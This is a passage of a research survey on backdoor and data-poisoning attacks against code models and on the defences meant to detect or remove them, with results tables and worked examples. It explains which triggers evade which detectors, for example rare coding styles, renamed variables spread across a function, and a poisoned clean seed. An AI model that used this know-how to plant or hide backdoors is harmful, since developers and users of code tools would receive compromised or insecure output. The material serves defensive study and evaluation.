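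Activation clustering failed on all three kinds of trigger. It relies on poisoned examples forming a small, separate group. At 5% poisoning, the smaller group contained 36% to 48% of the data, and at most 12.25% of that group was poisoned. Dead-code triggers also escaped detection, so the test provides no evidence that renamed variables are harder to detect by clustering than dead code. Yang and colleagues did not report the attack success rate after this defence.

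Adaptive triggers make the attack slightly less reliable. Failed attacks were mostly on short functions, which have fewer names to change. The functions averaged about 50 tokens in failed attacks and 77 in successful ones.

### What human reviewers noticed

Yang and colleagues also asked three software engineers, each with at least four years of Python experience, to look for poisoned functions in samples of 375. The engineers found every fixed trigger, 88.89% of the grammatical ones and 4.45% of the adaptive ones. They averaged 44 minutes on the fixed triggers and 126 minutes on the adaptive ones. One engineer noticed the same exception statement three times and found the rest with the editor's search function. With the renamed variables he had nothing to search for and marked messy code as poisoned. Almost everything the engineers flagged in the adaptive sample was clean.

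That study had only three reviewers, and a larger one found AFRAIDOOR easier to spot. Ye and colleagues asked 20 people with computer science backgrounds to review sets of 50 snippets, about a quarter of them poisoned. The participants were split into two groups of ten, which decided by majority vote. One group found 58% of AFRAIDOOR's examples and the other found 75%. Poison was much more common than in the engineers' samples, and the participants had learned about backdoors in images or text beforehand. Neither study resembles ordinary code review, where reviewers aren't warned to expect poison.

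### Code search: a smaller change and a true description

*Backdooring Neural Code Search* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes BADCODE, an attack on code search that makes an even smaller change. It adds a short ending to one function or variable name, such as turning `add()` into `add_num()`. The attacker picks a word that programmers often search for, such as "file", and adds the ending to functions whose descriptions contain it. The trained model ranks any code with that ending higher when a query includes the word. The attacker can use this to promote vulnerable code.

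Each poisoned function keeps its true description, so there is no label flip. An auditor who compares the code with its description will find that they match.

Sun and colleagues tested CodeBERT and CodeT5 by taking snippets from the middle of the results list and measuring how far the trigger raised them. BADCODE moved them to an average position 11.13% of the way down the list, compared with 27.72% for a fixed dead-code trigger and 31.42% for a grammatical one. In a long list, 11% is still too far down for most programmers to see, and only 1.58% of the snippets reached the top five. The attack is more dangerous when the vulnerable snippet already ranks well. Of the snippets that started in eleventh place, 78.75% reached the top ten and 40.06% reached the top five.

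Neither spectral signatures nor activation clustering worked against BADCODE. Spectral signatures found 5% to 8% of the poisoned examples while wrongly flagging 7% to 10% of the clean ones. Activation clustering found 4% to 17%, and in every configuration it flagged a larger share of clean examples than of poisoned ones. Both defences also failed on the dead-code triggers, so renaming alone cannot explain the failures.

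The true descriptions may partly explain this. In AFRAIDOOR's tests, all the poisoned functions had the same answer, which encourages a model to represent them alike. In code search, each poisoned function has its own description, so training does less to encourage similar representations.

Repetition in the poisoned code may also affect how well spectral signatures work. *Generalized Adversarial Code-Suggestions* (2024), which studied attacks on code completion, suggests that the method mainly detects near-duplicates rather than the trigger itself. When the poisoned dataset contained almost no near-duplicates, deleting the 2% of examples with the highest outlier scores removed only about 1.6% of the poisoned ones, no better than random deletion. The paper cautions that the choice of layer is crucial and differs between models, so the result is not conclusive.

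In Sun and colleagues' human study, six undergraduates reviewed 100 snippets for each attack, 25 of them poisoned. Their F1 scores, which combine precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, were between 0.35 and 0.46 for BADCODE and between 0.87 and 0.98 for grammatical dead code. Between 38% and 55% of the snippets they flagged in the BADCODE set were poisoned, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

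### Coding style as the trigger

Uniform renaming defeats both of these attacks, but it does not defeat most variants of the December 2025 attack by Ye and colleagues, which uses rare coding styles as triggers. Ye and colleagues listed 25 stylistic patterns, such as writing `i = i + 1` instead of `i++`, and chose triggers that occur in less than 10% of publicly available code.

The attack needs a rare pattern. When a pattern occurred in 60% of the clean examples, the average attack success rate fell below 50%, because the training data contained too many ordinary functions written that way. With rare patterns and 5% poisoning, the attack succeeded more than 93% of the time on all four tasks in the main CodeBERT test. At 1% poisoning, the success rate ranged from 70% in defect detection to 98% in code repair.

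Ye and colleagues tested the attack, AFRAIDOOR and a fixed dead-code trigger against four defences at a 10% poisoning rate. The two newer defences were BadActs, which pulls unusual activations back into the range seen on clean data, and DAN, which measures how far an example lies from clean examples in the model's intermediate layers. The table gives the recall of each defence.

| Model | Trigger | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures | BadActs | DAN |
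|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5 | AFRAIDOOR | 44.69% | 81.68% | 67.03% | 71.79% |
| CodeT5 | Dead code | 40.00% | 43.60% | 51.63% | 73.21% |
| CodeT5 | Rewritten style | 16.07% | 19.47% | 16.93% | 21.07% |
| StarCoder | AFRAIDOOR | 99.27% | 43.59% | 45.42% | 45.42% |
| StarCoder | Dead code | 100% | 23.20% | 62.43% | 62.40% |
| StarCoder | Rewritten style | 48.40% | 30.27% | 2.40% | 3.47% |

Rewritten styles were the hardest to detect in seven of the eight comparisons. In the eighth, spectral signatures on StarCoder found even fewer of the dead-code triggers. The figures for individual models are clearer than the 25.13% figure, which is given in the abstract as the gap in detection rates between the style-rewriting attack and the older ones, but in the results section as an upper limit on the detection rate.

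AFRAIDOOR did much worse here than in its original test. Spectral signatures detected 82% of its poisoned examples on CodeT5, almost twice the share they detected for dead code. On StarCoder, activation clustering detected 99% of them without flagging any clean examples. The higher poisoning rate and the different models and tasks may explain some of the difference. In both papers, the researchers' own new attack came out as the stealthiest in a comparison they had designed. The safest reading is that AFRAIDOOR can evade these defences in some settings, and that a defender can't assume it will fail on a given model.

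### Rewriting the code to remove the trigger

Ye and colleagues then tested two ways to remove their own triggers. The first was to convert all code to a single style. The trigger in this test moved a `for` loop's stopping condition into the body of the loop. Without any defence, the attack succeeded 89.09% of the time at 5% poisoning. Converting the loops to a different form of `for` loop cut that to 7.15%, with no loss of accuracy. Enforcing a style rule from another category left the success rate at 88.95%, and enforcing the trigger's own style raised it to 99.23%.

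A defender who always converts code to the most common style is unlikely to spread the trigger, because the attacker needs a rare one. Covering every kind of variation is harder. Ye and colleagues mention some they did not test, such as unusual language features and recursion in place of simple loops. Combined triggers are another problem. For a backdoor that used both a loop style and an increment style, removing the increment style lowered the average attack success rate only from 81% to 80%, while removing the loop style lowered it to 27%.

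The other method is to have a large language model rewrite each piece of code in a standard style. Ten models, including ChatGPT-4o and a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, each rewrote 100 poisoned examples per attack. This disrupted 92% to 100% of AFRAIDOOR's triggers, 78% to 99% of name endings like BADCODE's and 93% to 100% of dead-code triggers. The share of rewritten-style triggers disrupted ranged from 48% to 77% and averaged 63%. Larger models weren't reliably better. The paper calls the model with the 48% rate the most effective defence, but by the paper's own measure it was the least effective.

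Removing an average of 63% of triggers probably isn't enough. A corpus with 5% poison would still have about 1.8% after rewriting, and this attack worked well at 1%. The test also measured only whether the trigger survived, but a developer would need to know whether the rewritten code still worked and whether models trained on it were as good. Ye and colleagues consider the method too expensive for routine use on corpora of millions of files.

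### Testing against an attacker who knows the defence

Adaptive testing evaluates a defence against an attacker who knows how it works and designs the attack to get past it. (AFRAIDOOR's triggers are "adaptive" in a different sense, because they vary with the input.) Researchers could not have predicted the 1.42% recall for renamed variables from the 95% recall for dead code in summarisation, because the dead-code attacker had not tried to hide from spectral signatures.

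AFRAIDOOR is only partly an adaptive test. Yang and colleagues designed it to reduce the data shift that spectral signatures rely on, but they did not tune it against the detector. Research on images has gone further. *Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability* (2022) describes attacks designed to break the assumption that a network's internal representations separate poisoned images from clean ones. It tests them on three image datasets against spectral signatures, activation clustering and two later methods. The paper measures how much poison each defence removes, how many clean images the defence discards, and how the retrained model performs on triggered and clean images.

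A similar test for code would state what the attacker knows, such as the detection method, its settings or the model behind it. The attacker would then choose a trigger to minimise the detector's recall, and the test would measure attack success after retraining. Against a style-conversion defence, the attacker might only need to choose a style the converter doesn't handle. The test should also try other configurations of the defence, because an attack that beats the default may not beat a better one.

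### Small models, chosen labels and plenty of poison

CodeBERT has 125 million parameters, the base version of CodeT5 has 220 million, and StarCoder, the largest model tested, has only 3 billion. The tests therefore can't show how well the same triggers would work on the models in current coding assistants, or how visible they would be.

The attacker also chose the labels in AFRAIDOOR's tests, which is realistic for summarisation but much less so for a dataset labelled by annotators. As with the method name `create entry`, the poison is easy to spot by counting, because 15,000 training functions had exactly the same description. The tests do not show whether the attack would still work if the attacker varied the wording.

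The poisoning rates were high. Yang and colleagues reported AFRAIDOOR's attack success only at a 5% poisoning rate. BADCODE's main results used rates between 5% and 12%, and when Sun and colleagues cut the rate from 6.2% to 1.6% for the word "file", the promoted code's average position fell from 10% to 32% of the way down the list. AFRAIDOOR worked better at low rates in tests by Ye and colleagues, succeeding on at least 88% of triggered inputs at 1% poisoning. But 1% of the defect-detection training set is only about 220 functions, whereas 1% of the repositories in The Stack would be 300,000.

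## Finding triggers by how unnatural they make code: KillBadCode

Spectral signatures and activation clustering require the developer to train a model on the suspect data before looking for poison in it. KillBadCode, which *Show Me Your Code! Kill Code Poisoning* introduced in 2025, skips that step and uses a simple statistical model, built in seconds from clean code, to find tokens that look out of place across many files. It caught every poisoned example in its developers' tests, but in another team's test it missed about three-quarters of the examples poisoned by the AFRAIDOOR attack.

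### Naturalness and perplexity

Programmers write code that is simpler and more repetitive than programming languages require. In C, for example, `i <` very often follows `for (i = 0;`. Hindle and colleagues, who introduced the term "naturalness" for code, showed that even a fairly simple statistical model captures much of this regularity.

One such model is the n-gram model, which counts how often sequences of tokens occur and uses the counts to predict each token from the ones just before it. A 4-gram model uses the previous three tokens. If an attacker inserts a trigger into a function, the trigger should break the usual patterns, and the model should predict the function's tokens less well.

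For a piece of code *s* with N tokens, the average surprise per token is the cross-entropy:

H(*s*) = −(1/N) × Σ log₂ P(token *i* | the three tokens before it)

Perplexity is the same quantity on another scale:

perplexity(*s*) = 2^H(*s*)

A perplexity of 4 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely tokens. If the total surprise were not divided by N, deleting almost any token would lower it, because every token adds some surprise.

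Suppose an attacker renames the variable `r` to `r_rb`, and a model gives these made-up probabilities for the line `return r_rb`. The surprise of each token, in bits, is −log₂ of its probability.

| Token | Probability with `_rb` | Surprise | Probability without `_rb` | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `return` | 1/4 | 2 | 1/4 | 2 |
| `r` | 1/8 | 3 | 1/8 | 3 |
| `_rb` | 1/1024 | 10 | | |
| End of line | 1/32 | 5 | 1/2 | 1 |
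| Cross-entropy (average) | | 5 | | 2 |
| Perplexity | | 32 | | 4 |

The odd ending is unlikely in itself and also makes the next token harder to predict, so deleting it lowers the cross-entropy by 3 bits. Deleting `r` instead would leave `return _rb`, which is even stranger. If `_rb` had a probability of 1/4096 there, the cross-entropy would rise to about 6.3 bits.

### ONION judges one snippet at a time

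ONION, the outlier-word defence that Yang and colleagues tried against AFRAIDOOR, applies the same reasoning to ordinary text. It uses GPT-2, a general language model, to measure the perplexity *p₀* of a whole sentence and the perplexity *pᵢ* after deleting word *i*. The word's suspicion score is *p₀* − *pᵢ*, so a high score means that the sentence reads better without the word. *Expose Backdoors on the Way* (2022) used the smallest version of GPT-2, with 117 million parameters.

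ONION has trouble even with English. In *BadPre* (2021), putting two trigger words side by side got most poisoned sentences past it. In *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026), several newer text backdoors still worked 98% to 100% of the time after ONION had cleaned the input.

Code is harder still, because GPT-2 is unlikely to predict brackets and invented names well. Researchers replace it with a model trained on code, but that doesn't solve the problem. The KillBadCode team scored each token of a C function containing the trigger `if (exp(0.94) >= 11) print("exception");`. Every trigger token scored below zero, probably because removing one token from the trigger leaves a broken statement, which is harder to predict than the intact one. The ordinary tokens `static` and `uint8_t` scored above zero because real functions contain many mildly surprising words.

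A threshold on the score of a single token in a single function therefore flags the wrong code. In the KillBadCode tests, ONION used the 7-billion-parameter code model CodeLlama and flagged clean examples more often than poisoned ones on every task.

### The KillBadCode procedure

KillBadCode borrows the deletion test from ONION but judges each token by its effect on the whole dataset.

1. Collect about 2,000 clean code snippets in the same programming language. They need no labels. The KillBadCode team took theirs from CodeXGLUE.
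2. Split the snippets into tokens and build a 4-gram model from them.
3. For each snippet in the suspect dataset, compute the cross-entropy. Then delete one token at a time and compute it again.
4. If deleting a token lowers the cross-entropy, record the token and the size of the drop. Ignore the token if the cross-entropy rises or stays the same.
5. Add up the drops for each distinct token across all snippets, and rank the tokens by their totals.
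6. Treat the top ten as trigger tokens, and remove every training example that contains any of them.

The last step removes whole examples because a poisoned example also has the attacker's label or output. If the developer deleted only the trigger from a vulnerable function labelled "safe", the wrong label would stay in the training set.

Pooling the scores across the dataset is the main improvement on ONION. In the made-up example, suppose the harmless token `hex` saves 4 bits in each of 5 snippets, the trigger `_rb` saves 3 bits in each of 200, and the harmless token `buffer` saves 0.1 bits in each of 3,000. `hex` has the highest score within a single snippet, but across the dataset `_rb` totals 600 bits, `buffer` 300 and `hex` 20. KillBadCode reports the same pattern in real code, where `hex` scored higher than the trigger `rb` in one snippet but far lower in total.

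The example also shows two weaknesses. A common token that isn't a trigger can build up a high total and reach the top ten, and the developer then loses every example that contains it. A trigger's total also shrinks as the number of poisoned files falls. With 20 poisoned snippets instead of 200, `_rb` would total 60 and rank below `buffer`. The published tests went no lower than 1% poisoning. The method also cannot report that it found no triggers, so it would remove examples even from an unpoisoned dataset.

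Pooling can't fully explain the method's success, because step 4 ignores tokens whose removal makes the code less natural. If every token of a dead-code trigger behaved as it did in the ONION example, none would enter the ranking. Some must score above zero in other functions, but the team does not show which ones.

### Why a crude model works better than a large one

KillBadCode compared three language models as judges of how natural code is, and the simplest, a 4-gram model, worked best. The test used a defect-detection dataset poisoned with BADCODE's name endings. The 4-gram model found all the poisoned examples and wrongly flagged 3.81% of the clean ones. CodeBERT found 59.87% of the poisoned examples and flagged 65.24% of the clean ones. CodeLlama found all the poisoned examples but flagged 92.87% of the clean ones.

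The team's explanation is that a large model uses the whole function as context and adjusts to an odd token, whereas a 4-gram model uses only a few neighbouring tokens and was not trained on the odd one. With the 4-gram model, `rb` had an average score of 0.0490, more than twelve times that of the next token. With CodeBERT, it ranked behind ordinary words such as `Context` and `Map`. The method's score therefore reflects whether a token is new to the model more than whether the code is in good style.

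How the code is split into tokens matters just as much. With CodeLlama's tokenizer, KillBadCode found every poisoned example in the defect-detection tests. With CodeBERT's tokenizer, which splits code into larger tokens, average recall dropped to 8.37%. A larger token may contain the trigger as part of a longer name, so KillBadCode can't identify the trigger as a separate token.

### Results in twenty tests

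The main evaluation covered four tasks and five attacks, with 1% of the training examples poisoned. Two attacks were versions of BADCODE, one with a single name ending and one that chose randomly among five. Two used dead code, one fixed and one grammatical. The fifth renamed variables, following *Poison Attack and Defense on Deep Source Code Processing Models*. Each cell shows recall followed by the false positive rate, averaged over the five attacks.

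| Task | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures | ONION | KillBadCode | KillBadCode's running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defect detection | 27.2%, 26.2% | 26.1%, 13.1% | 25.1%, 69.2% | 100%, 10.1% | 20 minutes |
| Clone detection | 22.8%, 34.1% | 1.0%, 3.1% | 26.0%, 62.8% | 100%, 9.1% | 21 minutes |
| Code search | 16.8%, 26.8% | 7.4%, 8.9% | 43.1%, 79.5% | 100%, 6.1% | 43 minutes |
| Code repair | 55.0%, 31.1% | 1.1%, 3.2% | 32.0%, 73.7% | 100%, 2.0% | 5 minutes |

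Activation clustering and spectral signatures took between 36 minutes and almost 25 hours, most of it spent training a CodeBERT model on the poisoned data. ONION took between 17 and 43 hours.

The team also tried CodeDetector, the defence from *Poison Attack and Defense on Deep Source Code Processing Models*, which looks for single tokens that sharply reduce a model's accuracy. It has trouble with dead-code triggers because no single token in them has a large effect. One complete trigger cut a backdoored clone detector's F1 score from 98% to zero, but none of its tokens alone lowered the score by more than about one point. CodeDetector's recall was close to zero, though the team had to rebuild it from the published description, and its developers did not reply to their request for help.

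KillBadCode's false positives are a bigger problem than its average rate suggests. The abstract gives an average of 8.30%, but the twenty results average about 6.8%. They range from 0.5% to 23.4%, and the highest rate for each task comes from the attack that renames variables. In defect detection, that attack poisoned about 219 of 21,854 training examples, and KillBadCode would have removed roughly 5,070 clean examples along with the poisoned ones. Only about 4% of the deleted examples would have been poisoned. The reported precision of 77.56% would make sense only if there were about as many poisoned examples as clean ones.

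Losing those examples did little harm to the retrained models. CodeBERT's average accuracy in defect detection was 61.65% after cleaning, compared with 61.90% on the poisoned data and 63.50% on clean data. The attack success rate fell from 99.24% to 33.53%, close to the 30.82% for a model trained only on clean data.

One code-repair result conflicts with the reported 100% recall. The attack was meant to make the model output a small malicious program, which a clean model never produced. With 100% recall, no copy of that program should have remained in the training set. But after KillBadCode cleaned out the mixed name endings and the model was retrained, the attack still succeeded on 15.18% of triggered inputs. Either the recall was slightly lower than reported or something else in the test went wrong.

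### AFRAIDOOR

The KillBadCode team did not test AFRAIDOOR, but Chang, Huang and colleagues (2026) did in *Transferable Backdoor Attacks for Code Models via Sharpness-Aware Adversarial Perturbation*, which proposes a rival attack. They used three Python datasets, two tasks, CodeT5 as the victim model and a 5% poisoning rate.

KillBadCode again found practically all the fixed and grammatical dead code, but its F1 scores were only 35% to 45%. At full recall, those scores mean that about 21% to 29% of the examples it flagged were poisoned.

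Against AFRAIDOOR, KillBadCode's recall was between 22.7% and 29.3%. By the same arithmetic, only 7% to 11% of the examples it flagged were poisoned, not far above the 5% expected from random deletion. It still found more of the poisoned examples than ONION (4% to 16%) or spectral signatures (2% to 11%).

Pooling explains much of this, because AFRAIDOOR spreads its effect over many different names and no single name gets a high total. The names also tend to be real programming words, which a 4-gram model has probably seen. At this level of recall, more than 3% of the original dataset would remain poisoned, and AFRAIDOOR succeeded with 1% of the data poisoned in the tests by Ye and colleagues.

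### DetBadCode and its two extra checks

The journal version, *A Lightweight Defense against Code Poisoning Attacks Based on Code Naturalness* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2025), renames the method DetBadCode and adds two checks to reduce false positives.

The first check compares how often a candidate token appears under each label. For a task with labels 0 and 1, part of the score is

log (P(token | label 0) ÷ P(token | label 1))

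A token that is equally common under both labels scores 0, and the method drops it from the list. A real trigger should appear much more often under the attacker's label. The second part of the score measures how far the token distributions under the two labels differ overall, and only tokens at least three standard deviations from the norm stay on the list. Harmless tokens can also be more common under one label. In defect detection, the name of a notoriously unsafe C function would probably appear more often in functions labelled "vulnerable".

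The second check tests whether the token can be removed from each snippet without breaking the program or changing what a name means. For example, removing `rb` from `get_credential_rb` leaves a sensible name, so the snippet looks poisoned. If none of the candidate tokens in a snippet can be removed, DetBadCode keeps the snippet.

In defect detection, the two checks together cut the false positive rate from 14.88% to 2.04% for grammatical dead code and from 23.43% to 14.41% for renamed variables. Recall stayed at 100%, and the running time rose from 20 to 25 minutes. Gains were smaller in code search, where the average false positive rate over three attacks fell from 8.79% to 6.46%. This is expected, because search data has no pair of labels to compare, and Yuan and colleagues explain the label check only for two-label tasks.

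DetBadCode was also tested on triggers that a language model had written to fit the surrounding code. Its recall was 94.22% and its false positive rate was 23.52%. The reported attack success rate was 97.66%, but it is unclear whether this was measured before or after cleaning. If it was measured after, the few poisoned examples that DetBadCode missed were enough to install the backdoor.

### Rare but honest code

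Real code contains many unusual but harmless choices. Ye and colleagues found uncommon loop variables, such as `o`, `p` and `q` instead of `i`, `j` and `k`, in 3.25% of The Stack's C examples. If a name that common reached KillBadCode's top ten, a developer with 500,000 files would lose about 16,000 of them. Names that appear in only a few files are less likely to reach the top ten, because their totals stay low.

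Another worry is that the method could mistake legitimate dead code for a trigger. KillBadCode reports an encouraging but small comparison of 20 clean snippets that already contained dead code with 20 that contained a planted trigger. The legitimate dead code lowered perplexity by 0.267, while the planted code raised it by 0.150. Programmers usually write a debugging branch about the function it sits in, so its words fit the surrounding code.

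### Triggers made of ordinary tokens

An attacker who knows about KillBadCode could choose a more natural trigger. KillBadCode simulates this by generating words that fit the context while staying close to `rb`, and by placing one of BADCODE's five endings wherever CodeBERT scored it as least surprising. Average recall fell only slightly, to 96.48% and 94.93% respectively. Neither simulated attacker was very capable, though. The second still had to use one of five odd endings, and it chose where to put them using CodeBERT rather than the model the defence uses.

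The team also tried `get` as a trigger in code search. It appears in 61.48% of the Python dataset and barely disturbs the 4-gram model, but it did not work as a trigger. Code containing `get` ranked, on average, 52% of the way down the results, compared with about 5% for code containing `rb`. Like a common coding style, `get` appears in too many ordinary functions to be a reliable cue.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) reached a compatible result for summarisation in *Which Factors Make Code LLMs More Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks?* Rarer trigger tokens gave a higher attack success rate and set off the backdoor by accident less often. An attacker who chooses common tokens to look natural therefore gives up some reliability.

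This trade-off leaves room for triggers between `rb` and `get`, such as Ye and colleagues' rare coding styles, which consist of ordinary tokens. Ye and colleagues did not test KillBadCode, but Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that DetBadCode may be less effective against backdoors based on style or large-scale refactoring. Checks for odd tokens also fell short in *Breaking Customized LLMs for Coding* (2026), which used valid code patterns as triggers and placed the backdoor in a coding assistant's instructions.

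### The clean code has to be clean

The 2,000 seed snippets can come from a different source than the suspect data. KillBadCode still found all the poison in a clone-detection dataset with a 4-gram model built from an unrelated Java collection.

A contaminated seed is far more serious. When Yuan and colleagues poisoned 0.5% of the seed with the trigger they were looking for, which is ten snippets in a seed of 2,000, recall fell from 100% to 0.11%. This happens because the trigger is no longer new to a model trained on a few examples of it.

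As practical precautions rather than guarantees, they suggest taking the seed from well-vetted benchmarks, splitting the seed into parts and comparing the tokens each part flags, or starting from a small verified set and slowly expanding it. Splitting the seed helps only if some parts are free of the trigger. An old benchmark is harder for today's attackers to tamper with, but it may lack recent libraries and names, which would then look suspicious.

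### Insecure code can be perfectly natural

Perplexity measures how unusual code is, and insecure code is common. A 4-gram model will assign low perplexity to a widely used but outdated setting, and may assign higher perplexity to a newer, safer one. The "clean" seed code is also free only of triggers, so it can still contain weaknesses.

KillBadCode can therefore catch an insecure-suggestion backdoor only through its trigger. If the trigger already occurs in ordinary files, there may be no odd token to find. KillBadCode also misses triggers in comments, because it examines only the code. DetBadCode's label check can't help with unlabelled completion files. None of the twenty tests covered code completion.

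## Cleaning suspicious inputs at run time: OSeqL and CodePurify

OSeqL and CodePurify need only a finished model and the piece of code it is being given, which may contain a trigger. A firm can therefore use them when it doesn't have the training data that KillBadCode cleans. Both rely on occlusion, hiding part of an input to see how the model's output changes. If a backdoor controls the output, hiding the trigger should change it sharply, while hiding anything else should have much less effect.

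Occlusion can expose a trigger that looks like ordinary code because it measures how hiding part of the input affects the suspect model, whereas ONION judges how natural the text is.

### Hiding one line at a time

*Occlusion-based Detection of Trojan-triggering Inputs in Large Language Models of Code* (Hussain, Rabin and colleagues, 2023) presents OSeqL, a five-step method for models that answer yes-or-no questions, such as defect and clone detectors.

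1. Run the model on the whole input and record the label and the probability score.
2. Delete one line, run the model again and record the new label and score. Do this for every non-empty line.
3. Look for outliers among the scores with a standard statistical test.
4. Discard any outlier where the label stayed the same, because removing a real trigger should flip the label.
5. Report the remaining line whose removal moved the score furthest. If no line remains, report that the input has no trigger.

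A person then checks the reported line, for example to see whether it is dead code. In one C function, the trigger was an unused variable, `int capacity = 5333;`. The outlier threshold was about 0.0015, and only the version without the trigger scored above it. In a second function, two lines were outliers, and step 5 correctly picked the trigger.

Hussain and colleagues tested OSeqL on five small pre-trained models with single-line dead-code triggers. Recall was above 90% in almost all configurations, and OSeqL identified the exact trigger line in 98% of cases on average. But it flagged about 55% of clean functions in defect detection and 75% of clean pairs in clone detection. If one function in a thousand contained a trigger, a reviewer would have to check about 550 false alarms to find it.

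In defect detection, 39% of the false alarms were lines containing a single curly brace. Deleting a brace breaks the syntax, which can change the model's answer. With CodeBERT and one of the outlier tests, ignoring braces cut the false alarms from 266 to 122 out of 448 clean functions.

Braces were rare in clone detection, so they don't explain the false alarms there. Because of step 4, OSeqL can flag a clean pair only if deleting one line flips the answer. This happened surprisingly often, given that the pairs averaged 68 lines and the detectors were 95% to 97% accurate. Hussain and colleagues do not explain why.

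### How CodePurify finds and replaces a trigger

OSeqL leaves the final decision to a person. It also has trouble with identifier triggers, because a renamed variable can appear on several lines and deleting one line leaves the others. *CodePurify* (Mu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tries to solve both problems with entropy-based purification. It hides each name everywhere it occurs, decides automatically whether the input looks poisoned, and replaces the suspicious part.

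1. Parse the code and list its identifiers and statements. A multi-line `if` or loop counts as one statement.
2. For each item on the list, make a copy of the code with that item masked, meaning replaced by placeholders. In a masked statement, keep keywords such as `return`.
3. Run the model on every copy and record how much its confidence in the original answer changes.
4. Calculate the entropy of those changes, which measures how evenly they are spread.
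5. If the entropy is below a threshold, treat the input as poisoned. Mask the item with the largest change, let CodeBERT fill the gap with likely code, and run the model on the result.

CodeBERT can fill the gap because it was trained to predict hidden tokens. Replacing a name is safer than deleting it, because deletion would often break the program.

The entropy test relies on a difference that Mu and colleagues observed between poisoned and clean code. In a triggered function, one item has almost all the influence on the answer. In a clean function, many items have some. If I(*i*) is the change in confidence when item *i* is masked, the formulas are

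p(*i*) = e^I(*i*) ÷ Σ e^I(*j*)

H = −Σ p(*i*) × log p(*i*)

The first formula turns the changes into shares that add up to 1. The second gives a low value if one share dominates and its highest value if all shares are equal. The table applies both formulas to two invented functions with four items each. The model is 99% confident in its answer for the triggered function and 70% confident for the clean one.

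| Item masked | Triggered function: new confidence (change) | Clean function: new confidence (change) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.19 (0.80) | 0.60 (0.10) |
| Second | 0.97 (0.02) | 0.58 (0.12) |
| Third | 0.98 (0.01) | 0.61 (0.09) |
| Fourth | 0.98 (0.01) | 0.59 (0.11) |
| Entropy | 1.32 | 1.39 |

The triggered function has the lower entropy, and its first item is clearly the most suspicious. But the gap is small, and both values are far above 0.1, the threshold that Mu and colleagues recommend when no clean samples are available for tuning. With the formulas as printed, no function with two or more items can score below 0.58. Entropy also rises with length, so a triggered function with 40 items, one of which causes a change of 0.80, would score 3.68, far more than the short clean function.

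The published formula probably leaves out some rescaling. If the changes were in percentage points (80 instead of 0.80), the triggered function would score almost exactly zero and the clean one 0.95, so a threshold of 0.1 would separate them. In their experiments, Mu and colleagues set the threshold by choosing how many clean samples to leave untouched.

### CodePurify against four other defences

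Mu and colleagues tested CodePurify on CodeBERT and CodeT5 with three tasks, four attacks and two poisoning rates, 1% and 5%. Three attacks inserted dead code and one renamed identifiers. They compared CodePurify with four other defences. Spectral signatures and activation clustering cleaned the training data before retraining, while ONION and OSeqL cleaned inputs at run time. The table shows the average attack success rate under each defence, with performance on clean inputs in parentheses, measured by accuracy for the two detection tasks and BLEU for program repair.

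| Task and model | No defence | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | ONION | OSeqL | CodePurify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defect detection, CodeBERT | 99.9% (62.5) | 65.5% (62.6) | 69.4% (57.4) | 74.5% (58.0) | 63.8% (58.0) | 44.2% (62.3) |
| Defect detection, CodeT5 | 99.1% (60.5) | 69.4% (60.2) | 84.6% (56.1) | 64.2% (56.4) | 74.8% (52.3) | 4.3% (59.6) |
| Clone detection, CodeBERT | 100% (96.9) | 100% (96.5) | 91.0% (93.3) | 96.7% (95.9) | 57.3% (94.8) | 18.0% (96.6) |
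| Clone detection, CodeT5 | 100% (97.3) | 100% (97.1) | 80.7% (93.0) | 95.6% (96.1) | 57.3% (94.5) | 16.9% (95.8) |
| Program repair, CodeBERT | 99.5% (83.3) | 74.9% (83.3) | 14.6% (83.0) | 47.6% (47.8) | Not applicable | 2.4% (83.1) |
| Program repair, CodeT5 | 99.0% (83.6) | 73.0% (83.6) | 14.7% (83.6) | 59.7% (57.4) | Not applicable | 2.6% (83.5) |

CodePurify had the lowest average attack success rate in every row and never lowered performance on clean inputs by more than 1.5 points. It did especially well against renamed identifiers, where attacks still succeeded 89% to 99% of the time with OSeqL.

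The defect-detection figures are harder to interpret. On CodeBERT, part of the remaining 44.2% attack success rate is probably ordinary error, since a clean CodeBERT detector in the KillBadCode tests misclassified 31% of triggered vulnerable functions as safe. On CodeT5, the 4.3% rate is suspiciously low. The model labelled about 96% of vulnerable functions correctly after purification, although its overall accuracy was only about 60%. CodeBERT's replacement text may bias the model towards predicting "vulnerable", which would lower the attack success rate without restoring the model's ability to tell vulnerable code from safe code.

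The entropy test protects clean code. When Mu and colleagues removed it and purified every input, attack success fell slightly further, but BLEU in program repair dropped by 25% on CodeBERT and 32% on CodeT5.

CodePurify was also faster than the other run-time defences. In defect detection, an input took 0.01 seconds with no defence, 0.21 with CodePurify, 0.45 with OSeqL and 2.47 with ONION. CodePurify made each prediction take about 21 times as long because it runs the model once for every identifier and statement. In program repair, it raised the time per input from 0.34 to 0.82 seconds, or about 2.4 times as long. The two training-time defences added no delay per input, but filtering and retraining took between 1 and 24 hours.

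### Triggers in more than one place

OSeqL and CodePurify hide one part of the code at a time, so they work best when a single part contains the whole trigger. AFRAIDOOR spreads its trigger across many renamed variables. If a function has six renamed variables and any three are enough to activate the backdoor, hiding one leaves five, and the model's confidence barely changes.

The entropy test would then score the function as clean, because it measures how evenly the changes are spread and not how large they are, so six tiny changes look like six moderate ones. The same could happen with two copies of a dead-code trigger, since either copy would keep the backdoor active while the other was masked. Masking items in pairs would help, but a function with 40 items has 780 pairs. Neither team tested AFRAIDOOR or the rewritten-style triggers of Ye and colleagues.

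Occlusion can also point to code that nobody planted. In a model with a natural backdoor, an ordinary variable name may strongly affect the answer, and CodePurify might replace it. That could correct a wrong prediction, but it could also discard useful information. In a 2026 study, Chen and colleagues found that unlearning effectively reduced natural backdoors, while none of the other defences they tested did so consistently.

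### When the output is code instead of a label

OSeqL's occlusion method needs a classifier's label, which can flip, and the confidence score for that label. It cannot handle program repair, because a repaired function has no opposite label.

CodePurify needs only the model's confidence in its output. For program repair, Mu and colleagues averaged that confidence over all the tokens of the model's original answer. This worked well, but in the attack they tested, the model replaced its entire answer with a fixed piece of buggy code containing an infinite loop, so hiding the trigger would affect its confidence in nearly every token.

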